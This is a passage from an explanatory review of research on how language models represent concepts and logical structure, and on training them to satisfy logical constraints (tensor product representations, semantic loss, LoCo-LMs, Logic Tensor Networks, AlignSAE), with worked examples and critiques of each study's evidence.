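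### Replacing hidden states with an equation

A rule's meaning depends on which concepts it contains and how they are arranged. "If bird then animal" and "if animal then bird" contain the same concepts, but only the first is true. If a hidden state were just the sum of its concept vectors, the model would represent both rules identically. Keeping track of which concept plays which role is what cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

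In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks use tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, proposed decades earlier. A tensor product representation pairs each element of a structure (a filler) with its place in the structure (a role). For each pair, multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a table of numbers. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

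Take invented vectors "bird" = (2, 1) and "animal" = (1, 3), with the role "if" = (1, 0) and the role "then" = (0, 1). The "if" role puts its filler in the first column and the "then" role puts its filler in the second:

| | if | then |
|---|---|---|
| **If bird then animal** | 2 | 1 |
| | 1 | 3 |
| **If animal then bird** | 1 | 2 |
| | 3 | 1 |

Without roles, both rules would add up to (3, 4). With roles they differ, and anyone who knows the role vectors can read off which concept is in which place. A network wouldn't store the numbers this neatly, so the researchers allow the table to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

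E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for filler i and role i, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W does the stretching and rotation, and b does the shift.

Their method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object.
2. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's hidden states.
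3. They put the equation's output into the network in place of its own hidden states and count how often the final answer is still right.

The equation is rigid enough that this can easily fail, so the method doesn't simply find structure everywhere. In small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, roles based on each letter's place from both ends kept average accuracy at 97.3% or above for every combination of network and task. Giving all letters the same role failed on these tasks, but it worked well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

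The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in four domains: arithmetic, logic (syllogisms), code execution, and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question). The researchers replaced the hidden states for each problem's input at every layer and left only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. When the replacements used roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The fit was best when each token's vector represented that token and everything before it, each with its own role.

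The equation also allows precise edits. To change one part of a structure, the researchers subtract the predicted vector for the old filler-role pair and add the vector for the new one. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In a sentence about economists stopping polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model then answered as though it had read about polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing a word usually worked even when they edited only that word's hidden states, but moving a word to a new role worked much worse that way. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many tokens, and a probe or sparse autoencoder that reads one token at a time could miss it.

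A network might store "cats as subject" as a single unrelated concept, with no general way of combining "cats" and "subject". To test for this, the researchers withheld certain pairs while fitting the equation and then checked whether it predicted them. Its predictions were well above chance for almost every network and for all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic.

This is much stronger evidence than the similarity scores for reasoning paths, because it shows that GPT-OSS uses the structure to produce its answers. But it doesn't explain how the model makes the inference. The fillers are words from the input, so the equation describes how the model represents the premises and the list of possible conclusions. Representing them well doesn't guarantee that the model will work out which conclusion follows, and syllogisms were its worst task, at 76%.

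There are other limits. The researchers chose the roles themselves and generated the problems from templates, so they could parse them exactly. They studied the four domains in only one model, using about 3,000 GPU hours. A richer set of roles can always reproduce a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't identify the roles that the network uses. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that networks often fail on familiar words in unfamiliar positions, which a systematic scheme of roles ought to prevent. They suggest that a network may develop well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

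They think networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them, and one of their results suggests that exactness would help. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the hidden state at its final period. The decoder was right 71% of the time with GPT-OSS's real hidden states from the middle layer and 96% of the time with the equation's cleaner version, although it wasn't trained on such vectors. This doesn't show that cleaner vectors would improve GPT-OSS's reasoning, because the test only measured sentence reconstruction.

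### Facts by order of mention

For complex sentences, roles based on word position fitted those period vectors better than grammatical roles did. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), a later paper by the lead researcher on reasoning paths, finds a similar dependence on order when a model looks up a stated fact.

Suppose the context is "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, and averaged the change over many such lists. If the model looked facts up by name, the average would be useless for a list about other people. Instead, it worked as a steering vector that meant roughly "go from the first fact to the second". In a list that begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding it to the question about Petra should produce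 "amaranth". Zhou tested this with lists of four facts and every change from one position to another:

| Model | Steered to the intended fact | Best possible, using the list's own hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

Random vectors of the same length worked at most 0.01% of the time. The models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact, and in each model at least 96% of questions about Carol produced hidden states typical of the second fact.

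This is a form of abstraction, since the same vector works for new names and even new relations, but it differs from the abstraction logic uses. A forward-chaining program finds a fact by matching its content, so the order of the premises doesn't matter. Zhou also found that the representations of later positions lie close together, which makes the first fact the easiest to retrieve. That could matter in a long problem with many premises, although the experiments tested only single lookups, and the models answered most of those correctly. When unrelated sentences were mixed into the paragraphs, steering worked less often, at 44.5% in Qwen and 14.0% in Llama.

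### Categories and their members

Rules like "if albatross, then bird" should be the easiest kind of logic to find in a model, because ordinary text is full of them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors a model uses to score each candidate next token. They report that categories at the same level, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which for four categories is a tetrahedron. They also report that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it.

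If a is the "animal" vector and d is the refinement, then "bird" is a + d, and reading how strongly it expresses "animal" gives

a · (a + d) = a · a + a · d = a · a

because perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. The "bird" vector is exactly as much an animal as "animal" is. Replacing the bird refinement with the fish one changes the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. In this arrangement, coherence would follow from geometry alone.

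Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained similar results from random data, and argue that the geometry arises trivially in spaces with so many dimensions. A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 words have random, mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. We label all of them "animals" and any 20 of them "birds", and represent each category by the average of its members' vectors. The dot product of "animals" with itself is 0.01, and so is the dot product of "animals" with "birds", because the two averages share 20 words, each with weight 1/100 in one and 1/20 in the other. The difference between the two category vectors is therefore perpendicular to "animals", even if none of the words has anything to do with animals. Park and colleagues estimated their vectors with a more elaborate method, but perpendicularity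 alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) treat the hierarchy as real and argue that it arises because words closer together in a taxonomy appear near each other more often in text. In their fitted example for organisms, the co-occurrence score falls to about 29% of its previous value with each extra link in the taxonomy. They prove that vectors learned from such statistics separate broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish), an order that random vectors would not be expected to follow. The pattern appeared in word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

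A hierarchy that comes from co-occurrence can be useful without working as a rule. "Albatross" is exactly as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "albatross", but being an albatross implies being a bird and not the reverse. The direction would have to come from something else, such as each word's depth in the tree, which the vectors also partly reflect. Park and colleagues' method also covers only concepts that are a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, by fitting a linear map from the specific concept at an early layer to the general one at a later layer. It treats recovering a category this way as weaker evidence than an edit that stays consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. A logical rule would also require that consistency, and one response is to impose the taxonomy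 on the features from the start.

### The unstated middle of two hops

A model answering a two-hop question may or may not compute the intermediate conclusion. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested this with prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation is "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions Canada, which links Oshawa to Ottawa. A model could compute "Canada" first or go straight from city to capital.

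The researchers collected cities, universities and landmarks from over 40 countries and asked the model for the capital or telephone code of each one's country. They then took the output of a few attention heads on one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on a second. For example, the first prompt might pair universities with telephone codes and end with EPFL, in Switzerland, while the second pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham. If the heads carry only an answer, the inserted activity should push the model towards a telephone code. If they carry the country, the model should favour "Bern", which is the answer to neither prompt.

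In Gemma 2 27B, one pair of heads in layer 24 was mainly responsible for identifying the country. When the researchers transplanted the pair's output from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts, the expected capital entered the model's top ten candidates at least 73% of the time and became its first choice more than 40% of the time. Without the transplant, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The pair's outputs also grouped by country regardless of the type of question, so its output for Italy was much the same whether the prompt concerned landmarks and codes or cities and capitals. Heads in deeper layers then turned the country into the required answer.

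Here an invariant representation does help produce the answer, unlike the concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found. However, the prompts vary less, since they are all English lists of pairs. The model also learned the facts in training, whereas tests of deduction usually provide the rules. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that case by studying models that infer a concept from a description after a few demonstrations. It finds a subspace of the hidden states that represents the task's structure and that the model uses during inference.

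Gemma 2 27B needed about 20 examples in the prompt to reach high accuracy on two-hop questions. As the number of examples grew, the country-carrying heads had more influence, and their outputs for different countries became more distinct. The 2-billion-parameter version had a weaker and noisier form of this two-hop mechanism and was much less accurate. Two sizes of one model can't establish a trend, but they fit the idea that larger models learn more of this structure in training. If so, added logic would be most useful for small models and for chains longer than two hops.

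## Training a model to satisfy logical constraints

Developers can change what training rewards when ordinary training leaves gaps in a model's logical structure. A language model's training loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Researchers can turn a rule such as "if albatross, then bird" into an additional loss term, which is large when the model's answers break the rule and near zero when they respect it. This penalty adds computation during training, but the trained model answers questions without a separate logic program.

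### Rules as penalties

A truth table contains only "true" and "false", while training needs a number that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, supplied one for programs that fill gaps in databases of facts. Such a program had one vector for each relation, such as "works for", and one for each pair of entities, such as a person and a company. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more probable the fact. If P(not A) is 1 − P(A), and P(A and B) is P(A) × P(B), the probability of a rule follows:

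P(if A then B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B))

The formula subtracts the probability of the one case that breaks the rule from 1. Rocktäschel added the negative logarithm of the result to the loss, so training adjusted the vectors to make both the facts and the rules probable.

The test used newspaper text and Freebase, a large public database, with 36 hand-checked rules, such as the rule that a person whom an article describes as a company's executive works for that company. In the hardest version, the training data contained no database facts for the relations the program had to predict. The program was scored on how high it ranked the true facts, with 1 being perfect. It scored 0.03 without rules and 0.38 with the penalty. Applying the rules by logic alone, without vectors, scored 0.10. But a simple alternative, which applied the rules to the known facts, added the conclusions to the training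 data and then trained as usual, scored 0.33. The penalty's advantage also faded once training included more than about 30% of the database facts. A rule may therefore help mainly by supplying facts that are missing from the training data.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, applied the idea to BERT, which they trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. If sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. They turned this rule, and others about triples of sentences, into penalties for inconsistent predictions, which need no human labels, and trained BERT on them alongside labelled examples. In a test on 100,000 pairs of picture captions, among the pairs that BERT labelled contradictory in at least one order, the share that it did not label contradictory in both orders fell from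 60% to 24%. Accuracy on two standard test sets stayed at about 90% and 84%.

BERT became more consistent partly by predicting fewer contradictions. The number of pairs it called contradictory in either order fell from about 26,800 to 5,300. The effect is clearer for a rule about three sentences: if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Training cut violations from 1.8% of all triples to 0.2%. When the "if" part held, BERT still broke the rule 46.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% before, so nearly all the improvement came from the "if" part holding less often. That may be correct for randomly paired captions, since most of them are largely unrelated. But Li and colleagues warn that without any labels, the penalties can push every prediction to "neutral", which breaks no rule.

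### The semantic loss

Calanzone and colleagues brought the approach to language models that generate text. They call the results logically consistent language models, or LoCo-LMs, and train them with the semantic loss, a penalty that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a general rule, such as "if something is a bird, it is an animal", and put in a subject from the training facts.
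2. Ask the model about each proposition in the rule separately, and read its belief from the probability of "yes" or "true".
3. Add up the probabilities of all the rows of the truth table that satisfy the rule.
4. Take minus the logarithm of the total as the loss, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

The three basic constraints are negation, implication, and reverse implication. Negation requires the model to accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Implication is a rule such as "if bird, then animal", and reverse implication is "if not an animal, then not a bird". These two rules are logically equivalent, but they use different sentences, so a model can satisfy one while breaking the other. Training was done on negation, on implication, and on both together, with reverse implication kept for testing.

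In symbols, if pᵢ is the model's probability that proposition i is true, the loss for a rule is

loss = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the rows that satisfy the rule. In each row, the first product covers the propositions that are true there and the second covers those that are false. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to A, "an albatross is a bird", and only 0.4 to B, "an albatross is an animal":

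| A | B | Probability | Satisfies "if A then B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | **no** |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |

The probabilities of the satisfying rows add up to 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. Training can reduce the loss to 0.09 by raising P(B) to 0.9, or to 0.06 by lowering P(A) to 0.1. The second change would leave the model assigning a probability of only 0.1 to an albatross being a bird.

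The model's starting probabilities for A and B determine whether training mainly raises B or lowers A. If A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.4, the pressure to raise B is four times as strong as the pressure to lower A, measured on the log-odds scale that networks use internally. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.1, the loss is also 0.78, but the pressure to lower A is four times as strong. Both changes are logically valid, since "if A then B" allows a reasoner to conclude B from A, or to reject A because B is false.

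Calanzone and colleagues add known facts to the rule, and these determine which of these two moves training makes. If A is known to be true, only the top row counts, so the probability is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Training can then lower the loss only by raising P(A), P(B) or both. If A is known to be false, only the two bottom rows count. Their total is 1 − P(A), so the model learns nothing about B from the rule.

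Fixing A also simplifies the loss to −ln P(A) − ln P(B), which is the ordinary loss for a model trained on two labelled facts, "A is true" and "B is true". The rule contributes only the label on B, which one step of forward chaining could have supplied before training.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

Every extra proposition doubles the number of rows, so a rule with 20 propositions would need over a million of them at each training step. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this by compiling the rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Their example uses three propositions, that an albatross is a bird (p₁), that it breathes (p₂) and that it is an animal (p₃), and requires anything that is a bird or breathes to be an animal. Five of the eight rows satisfy this. Splitting on whether the albatross is an animal gives all five at once:

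P = p₃ + (1 − p₃)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the entity is an animal, the rules hold whatever the other two values are, so the four rows for that case sum to p₃. If it isn't an animal, the rules hold only if it is not a bird and does not breathe. With invented probabilities p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.4, the total probability of satisfying the rules is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.412.

The compiler follows two main restrictions to keep the answer exact. It adds only cases that cannot both be true, so it counts no row twice, and it multiplies only parts that share no propositions. The time to compute the loss is then proportional to the size of the circuit. In the reported experiments, compiling one rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. But no known method is fast for every formula, and some formulas need very large circuits.

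The main experiments barely needed circuits. The largest constraint used in training combines negation and implication over four statements, so its truth table has only 16 rows. When A is known to be true, only one row satisfies the constraint. Circuits would be more useful for rules with many conditions.

### Results on facts about new subjects

BeliefBank is a collection of simple true and false statements about animals, plants and objects. Calanzone and colleagues trained models on 1,072 statements about seven subjects (adder, albatross, ant, ape, computer, cypress and daffodil) and tested them on 12,636 statements about 85 others, such as the cheetah and the oak. Applying 2,224 general rules to the training subjects produced 14,005 specific rules. The training data had no labels for facts that appear only as conclusions, so the models had to infer them from the rules.

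Macaw, the question-answering model with 770 million parameters, began with an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency score of 0.83. ConCoRD, which uses a solver to change contradictory answers after the model has given them, raised both to 0.91. Training Macaw with the semantic loss instead raised them to 0.96 and 0.99. The trained model answered the test questions in 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD.

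Ordinary training on the same starting facts led Macaw to call almost everything false, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that model received neither the rules nor the conclusions. When the researchers gave both methods a random 10% of all the facts, conclusions included, ordinary training had an F1 of 0.91 and the semantic loss 0.89. With 75% of the facts, the scores were 0.97 and 0.95, and consistency was equal. The tables don't include Rocktäschel's simple alternative of deriving the conclusions first and training on them as labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the loss and how much from the extra facts.

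For Llama 2, the researchers averaged scores over four prompt formats. "Average" in the table below also includes three further scores for implication and reverse implication. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| Model | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
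| Same, reasoning step by step | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary training on labels | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| 7B, semantic loss for negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| 7B, semantic loss for implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| 7B, semantic loss for both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

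The model trained on both constraints was the most consistent overall and beat a model ten times its size. Training on implication alone produced nearly perfect scores for facts and implications, but that model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It had never seen a negated statement in training, and seems to have learned to ignore the word "not".

The baseline that used ordinary training reached an F1 of only 0.14 on the facts in its own training set, so something probably went wrong in training, and beating it proves little. Perplexity rose by 19% for the combined constraint and by 28% for implication alone, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm fluency. That increase is a real drawback for a model that has to do anything besides answer yes or no. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rose from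 0.52 to 0.78, but the paper lists the same perplexity of 78.22 before and after training. Since training changes the weights, the repeated figure is probably a mistake.

Another experiment came closer to testing coherence. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on facts about six broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", and tested whether it applied their properties to 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Before this training, the model scored 0.47 when shown two examples first. The model did pass properties down to subcategories it had not trained on, and implication consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But it became worse at reasoning in the other direction, with reverse implication falling from 0.84 to 0.59.

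### A test that always answering "yes" would pass

EntailmentBank is a possible test of whether this training helps with longer chains. It contains 302 trees of statements in which each conclusion supports the next, for example leading from "the ice melts" to "the mass of the ice will not change". Calanzone and colleagues ran their BeliefBank-trained models on these trees and counted how often a model accepted all the premises of a step but rejected the conclusion. Without this training, Llama 2 7B was consistent on 87% of steps in trees of depth one and 63% at depth five. The model trained on implication was consistent on 98% at every depth.

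Every statement in EntailmentBank is true, however, so a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. In the paper's count, the model trained on implication, given the choice of "yes" or "no", answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none. The other 78 answers were invalid. The model trained only on negation also answered "yes" nearly every time and scored 99% in this format, although it had learned nothing about implication.

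The model trained on both constraints could still answer "no", and it scored about 69% at every depth. The untrained model scored higher on shallow trees and lower on deep ones. When the allowed answers were "true" and "false", the trained model rejected two thirds of the true statements, about as many as the untrained model did. These results don't show that training on rules makes a model better at long chains. A fair test would need false conclusions as well as true ones, so that a model couldn't score well by agreeing with everything.

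### Treating beliefs as independent

The semantic loss multiplies the probabilities of different propositions as if they were independent, even when they are closely related. Rocktäschel's formulas had an extreme version of this problem, because they gave "A and A" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, when A had a probability of 0.9. The semantic loss avoids that error because a truth table has only one column for each proposition.

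Suppose a model has never come across the dunlin, a small wading bird, and is 50% sure that it is a bird and 50% sure that it is an animal. The model might also be certain that the dunlin is either both or neither. Those beliefs give the rule "if bird, then animal" a probability of 1, but the formula gives it 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and so a loss of 0.29. Training would push the model to become certain that the dunlin is an animal or that it isn't a bird, with no evidence for either.

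*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this point, using a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. If a model treats the lamps as independent, its loss reaches zero only when it is certain that one particular lamp is off, so it cannot satisfy the rule and stay unsure which one is lit. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes that the independence assumption causes this bias toward certainty. It repeats the traffic-light experiment and finds the bias only with what it calls a truncated version of the semantic loss. It adds that the earlier argument does not apply when the loss is one term added to an ordinary training loss.

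LoCo-LMs lack that last defence because they use the semantic loss alone. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can bias what a model learns. In practice the known facts limit the damage, because when the "if" part of a rule is true, only one row is acceptable and there is no legitimate uncertainty for the loss to remove. When the "if" part is false, the rule leaves open whether B is true, but the negation constraint still requires exactly one of "B" and "not B" to be true. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and any slight lean towards either lowers it. Repeated training can turn that lean into a firm belief that no fact or rule supports.

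### From answers to concepts

In their 2024 workshop paper, Calanzone and colleagues suggest that this kind of training can give structure to a model's "conceptual space", which would mean it stabilizes concepts as well as answers. However, their evidence comes from the model's answers. They compared its vectors for training and test subjects only to estimate how similar the subjects were, and did not check whether training moved the vector for "bird" closer to the one for "animal" or made it steadier across contexts.

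In Rocktäschel's programs, the vector for a relation was the program's entire representation of it, so a penalty for violating a rule changed that representation directly. Training a large language model on its answers can instead change the layers that turn a representation into "yes" or "no". Opiełka and colleagues found concept and function vectors that show a model's stable representation of a concept can be largely separate from the components that produce its answer.

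Results across prompt formats suggest that some of the learning was tied to the form of the answer. The model trained only on negation scored 0.92 when the allowed answers were "true" and "false" and 1.00 with "yes" and "no", apparently the two pairs used in training. It scored 0.01 with "correct" and "incorrect" and 0.00 with "right" and "wrong". A better grasp of negation would have carried over to these synonyms. The combined constraint did much better across formats, with negation scores from 0.76 to 0.91 in all four.

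The researchers asked each question separately, so they did not test whether a concept stays stable over a long text. Penalties can also act on the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model, which is closer to acting on the concepts themselves.

### Querying a network's concepts and correcting them

Wagner and Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, propose a loop in which people use logic to find out what a network has learned and then to change it. They use Logic Tensor Networks, a framework in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and arithmetic on those degrees replaces "and", "or" and "if … then". A statement about all inputs receives a kind of average of its truth over the available examples. The loop has four steps:

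1. A user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects examples with and without it.
2. A linear probe learns to recognise the concept from the network's activations at one layer.
3. The user asks how true a rule about the concepts is for the network, for instance "everything horse-like with stripes is a zebra".
4. If the network follows a rule the user dislikes, the user adds a better one to the training objective, trains further, and asks again.

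The researchers tried the method on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that others had trained on photographs. They fitted probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family, using 150 images with each concept and 150 without it. The rule that a striped, horse-like animal is a zebra had a truth of 0.98 over 3,000 images, so GoogLeNet classified a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, as a zebra. The researchers then added the rule that a striped, horse-like animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. After five rounds of further training, the new rule's truth rose from 0.09 to 0.94, and the truth of "this is a zebra" for the quagga image fell to 0.08.

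After the correction, the truth of "horse-like and striped" for the quagga image was still 0.97, so GoogLeNet had not satisfied the new rule by ceasing to recognise the quagga as horse-like or striped. This is better evidence about concepts than LoCo-LMs offer, because the rule refers to readings of the network's activations. But it comes from one image, the one that prompted the new rule, and Wagner and Garcez give no figures for how well GoogLeNet classified other photographs afterwards.

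They also summarise earlier work in which the same framework reduced unequal treatment of groups in predictions of income, credit risk and repeat offending. They have not tried the loop on a language model, and they mention GPT-4 only as a possibility for future research. One obstacle would be finding examples of each concept. A probe for "stripes" needs only a folder of photographs, but for "valid inference" or "bird", someone would have to choose texts that express the concept in every relevant context.

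Using degrees of truth also makes the penalty depend on how the user writes the rule. If A is again 0.9 and B is 0.4, the version of this arithmetic that Li and colleagues used gives "if A then B" a truth of 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, but gives the equivalent statement "not A, or B" a truth of 0.46. The semantic loss gives the same value to any two rules with the same truth table, which Calanzone and colleagues count as an advantage.

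### Work on newer models

Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 use rules to train or test newer models. The October 2026 paper *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, whose logic encoder found a pattern missing from a model's own hidden states, also presents a training method called LoGIST. It aims to make a model give the same answer to logically equivalent versions of a problem. The models trained only on problems about implication. The test then rewrote problems in four ways, including double negation and De Morgan's laws (for example, turning "not both" into "at least one is not"), and counted how often the answer changed. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

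| Type of training | Answers that changed | With LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | 20% | 16% |
| PPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 31% | 15% |
| GRPO, another form of reinforcement learning | 36% | 20% |

This is better evidence of invariance than the prompt formats in the LoCo-LM experiments, because the rewritten sentences differ in structure. However, most of the gain came from undoing a weakness of reinforcement learning, since plain supervised training was already about as consistent as GRPO with LoGIST.

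*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) combines a penalty for answering equivalent problems differently with three other stages of training. The first uses 11,200 examples that all begin by checking the stated facts. The second rewards the model for stopping when the premises contradict each other. A model may apply every rule correctly to premises that cannot all be true, a problem that this reward addresses and a rule such as "if A then B" cannot.

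More recent models don't necessarily need less of this training. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the semantic loss formula to measure consistency, without training the models. A model passed an item if the probability of the rule was higher than coin-flipping would give it, which is 0.75 for an implication. The smallest Gemma passed 80% of the implications, and the 12-billion-parameter version passed 45%. The share also fell with size in the other two families, from 69% to 50% in Llama and from 83% to 64% in Qwen. No model passed more than about 23% of the negation items.

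The test compares the probabilities a model gives to "dog" and "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a", adjusted for the number of plausible continuations. Small Gemma models tended to give "mammal" the higher probability and large ones "dog", which is how people usually write. An implication fails on this measure whenever the specific word is much more probable than the general one, so the larger models could fail it without having lost the information that dogs are mammals. Richardson and colleagues warn against reading the result as worse reasoning. It does show that applying a rule to next-word probabilities differs from applying it to answers to yes/no questions. A semantic loss based on next-word probabilities could train a model to write less naturally.

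The same paper explains why the loss works better with known facts. It measures the information in a constraint as

I = −log₂ (satisfying rows / all rows)

"If A then B" allows three of the four rows in the truth table for A and B, so it carries 0.42 bits of information. Negation allows two rows and carries 1 bit. Combining the implication with the fact that A is true leaves one row, which raises the information to 2 bits. Ordinary next-token training is the extreme case because the text fixes every token and leaves exactly one acceptable row. More informative constraints can produce stronger training signals, so Richardson and colleagues doubt that replacing ordinary training with weaker logical constraints would help. They see more promise in using constraints to identify which examples a model needs.

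*Position* (August 2026), which calls for training language models to be self-consistent, also keeps the ordinary loss. It adds a score for how well pairs of answers fit together, but without also training on correct answers, a model could do well on it by giving the same empty answer to every question.

People usually have to write the rules, which limits how many a developer can use. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026) had language models write them as formulas, then used the formulas in a semantic loss for other neural networks. Even correct formulas changed F1 by an average of between zero and 0.02, except on sudoku, where the rules exclude nearly every possible grid and F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. One formula that Qwen3-8B wrote for a different task lowered consistency by 0.23.

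## Building category relations into features read from the model

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and builds the rules into the SAE trained on its activations. Under the rule "if something is a cow, it is a mammal", the "mammal" feature should be active whenever the "cow" feature is. Ordinary SAEs often break such rules through feature absorption, and may not have a single "cow" feature.

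### One feature for each concept

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fix the list of concepts before training. Each concept gets one reserved feature, called a slot, and the remaining features, 10,000 or more, are free to represent whatever else the hidden state contains. They tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, after training it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. In each question, they asked for one of six facts about a person, such as a birth city, an employer or a university.

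The researchers then froze GPT-2 and trained the SAE on the hidden state at the end of each question. For 100 passes through the data the SAE learned only to reconstruct hidden states. For 500 more it also learned to match slots to concepts, using the ordinary loss for a classifier. If the slots have activations z₁ to z₆ and the question is about concept c, then

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

loss = −ln p(c)

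Suppose a question asks for a birth city, and the "birth city" slot has an activation of 3, "birth date" has 1 and the other four slots have 0. The "birth city" slot gets a probability of 0.75, so the loss is 0.29, and training lowers the loss by raising that slot's activation and reducing the others. A further loss term penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, and another trains each slot to help predict the answer.

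At the best layer, the strongest slot was the right one for every ordinary test question and for 91% of questions in wordings that the SAE had not seen. The slots also gave some control. When a question asked for a birth date, strengthening the "university" slot changed GPT-2's answer from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University". Such swaps produced the right new answer 85% of the time at the best strength, and 23% of the time at five times that strength. (The paper's abstract gives 94.8%, but its tables give 84.7%.)

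The correlation penalty mattered most for control. Without it, the slots still identified the relation in 69% of the unseen wordings, but fewer than 5% of swaps worked. The free features presumably held a second copy of the relation, which the edit left in place.

Yang and colleagues also tested two-hop questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" They had GPT-2 write the mentor's name and then the classmate's. In every test case, the "mentor" slot was strongest at the first name and the "classmate" slot at the second. A reader could therefore see which relation the model was applying at each hop, and long chains of reasoning need this kind of inspection.

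None of this made GPT-2 more accurate, because the researchers never changed the model. In the six-fact experiment, it correctly answered 80.9% of the questions in unseen wordings, whichever version of the SAE they attached. The researchers also point out that the tidy mapping from concepts to slots comes from the labels used in training, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself has one direction for each relation.

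### Features that depend on a parent

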